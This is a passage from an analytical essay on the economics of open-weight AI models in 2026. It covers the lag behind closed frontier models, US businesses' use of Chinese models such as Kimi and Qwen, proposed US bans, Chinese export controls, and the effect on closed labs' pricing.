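Companies can threaten to leave the frontier labs only if someone else offers a good model to start from. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using Artificial Analysis's test scores, that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

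A company that fine-tunes one of these models falls further behind the frontier in general ability during the work. Thomson Reuters took three months to turn Qwen 3.5 into a product. If another company took as long with K3.1 Pro and the frontier kept moving at its current pace, the result would be about six months behind at launch, or nine months with Ergo. The training has to make up that gap on the company's own tasks, which is feasible for a private programming language but much harder for general office work.

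Companies have had many models to choose from this year. In July alone, according to Tunguz, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, which has 975 billion weights and an Apache 2.0 licence. Tunguz also lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April. Meta, whose Llama models were once the usual starting point for American companies, could in principle supply them again, along with Amazon and OpenAI.

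For now, many American businesses prefer Chinese models. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, links this to the narrowing gap between Chinese models and closed American ones. In November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend that named Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor as examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models.

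The risk depends on how a company uses the model. If it downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, or with an American host, the Chinese developer doesn't receive its data. The company may still inherit the developer's political choices, as Thomson Reuters found with Qwen, or weaknesses that its own tests don't detect. It also relies on the developer for the next version.

A ban would strengthen the closed labs' position, at least at first. Suppose the customer in the earlier example had to replace a Chinese model with a weaker American one, and this raised the extra value of the lab's model from $3 million to $5 million. The most the lab could charge at 1 trillion tokens would rise from $5.70 to $7.70 per million. American open-weight developers would also benefit, and if they caught up, this maximum would fall again.

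China could restrict the supply too. In October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreign access through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

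On these terms, a company that has already built on Kimi K3 could keep using it, but later versions might not be released openly. Developers might also stop publishing their best weights for commercial reasons, since training is expensive and a free download brings in no revenue by itself. DeepSeek, for instance, was seeking $7.4 billion from investors in August, according to Nolan, and those investors will presumably want a return. If the Chinese releases stopped and nobody replaced them, a company could retrain its old model on new data, but the model would fall further behind the frontier every month. Labs would then have less and less reason to offer the company a discount.
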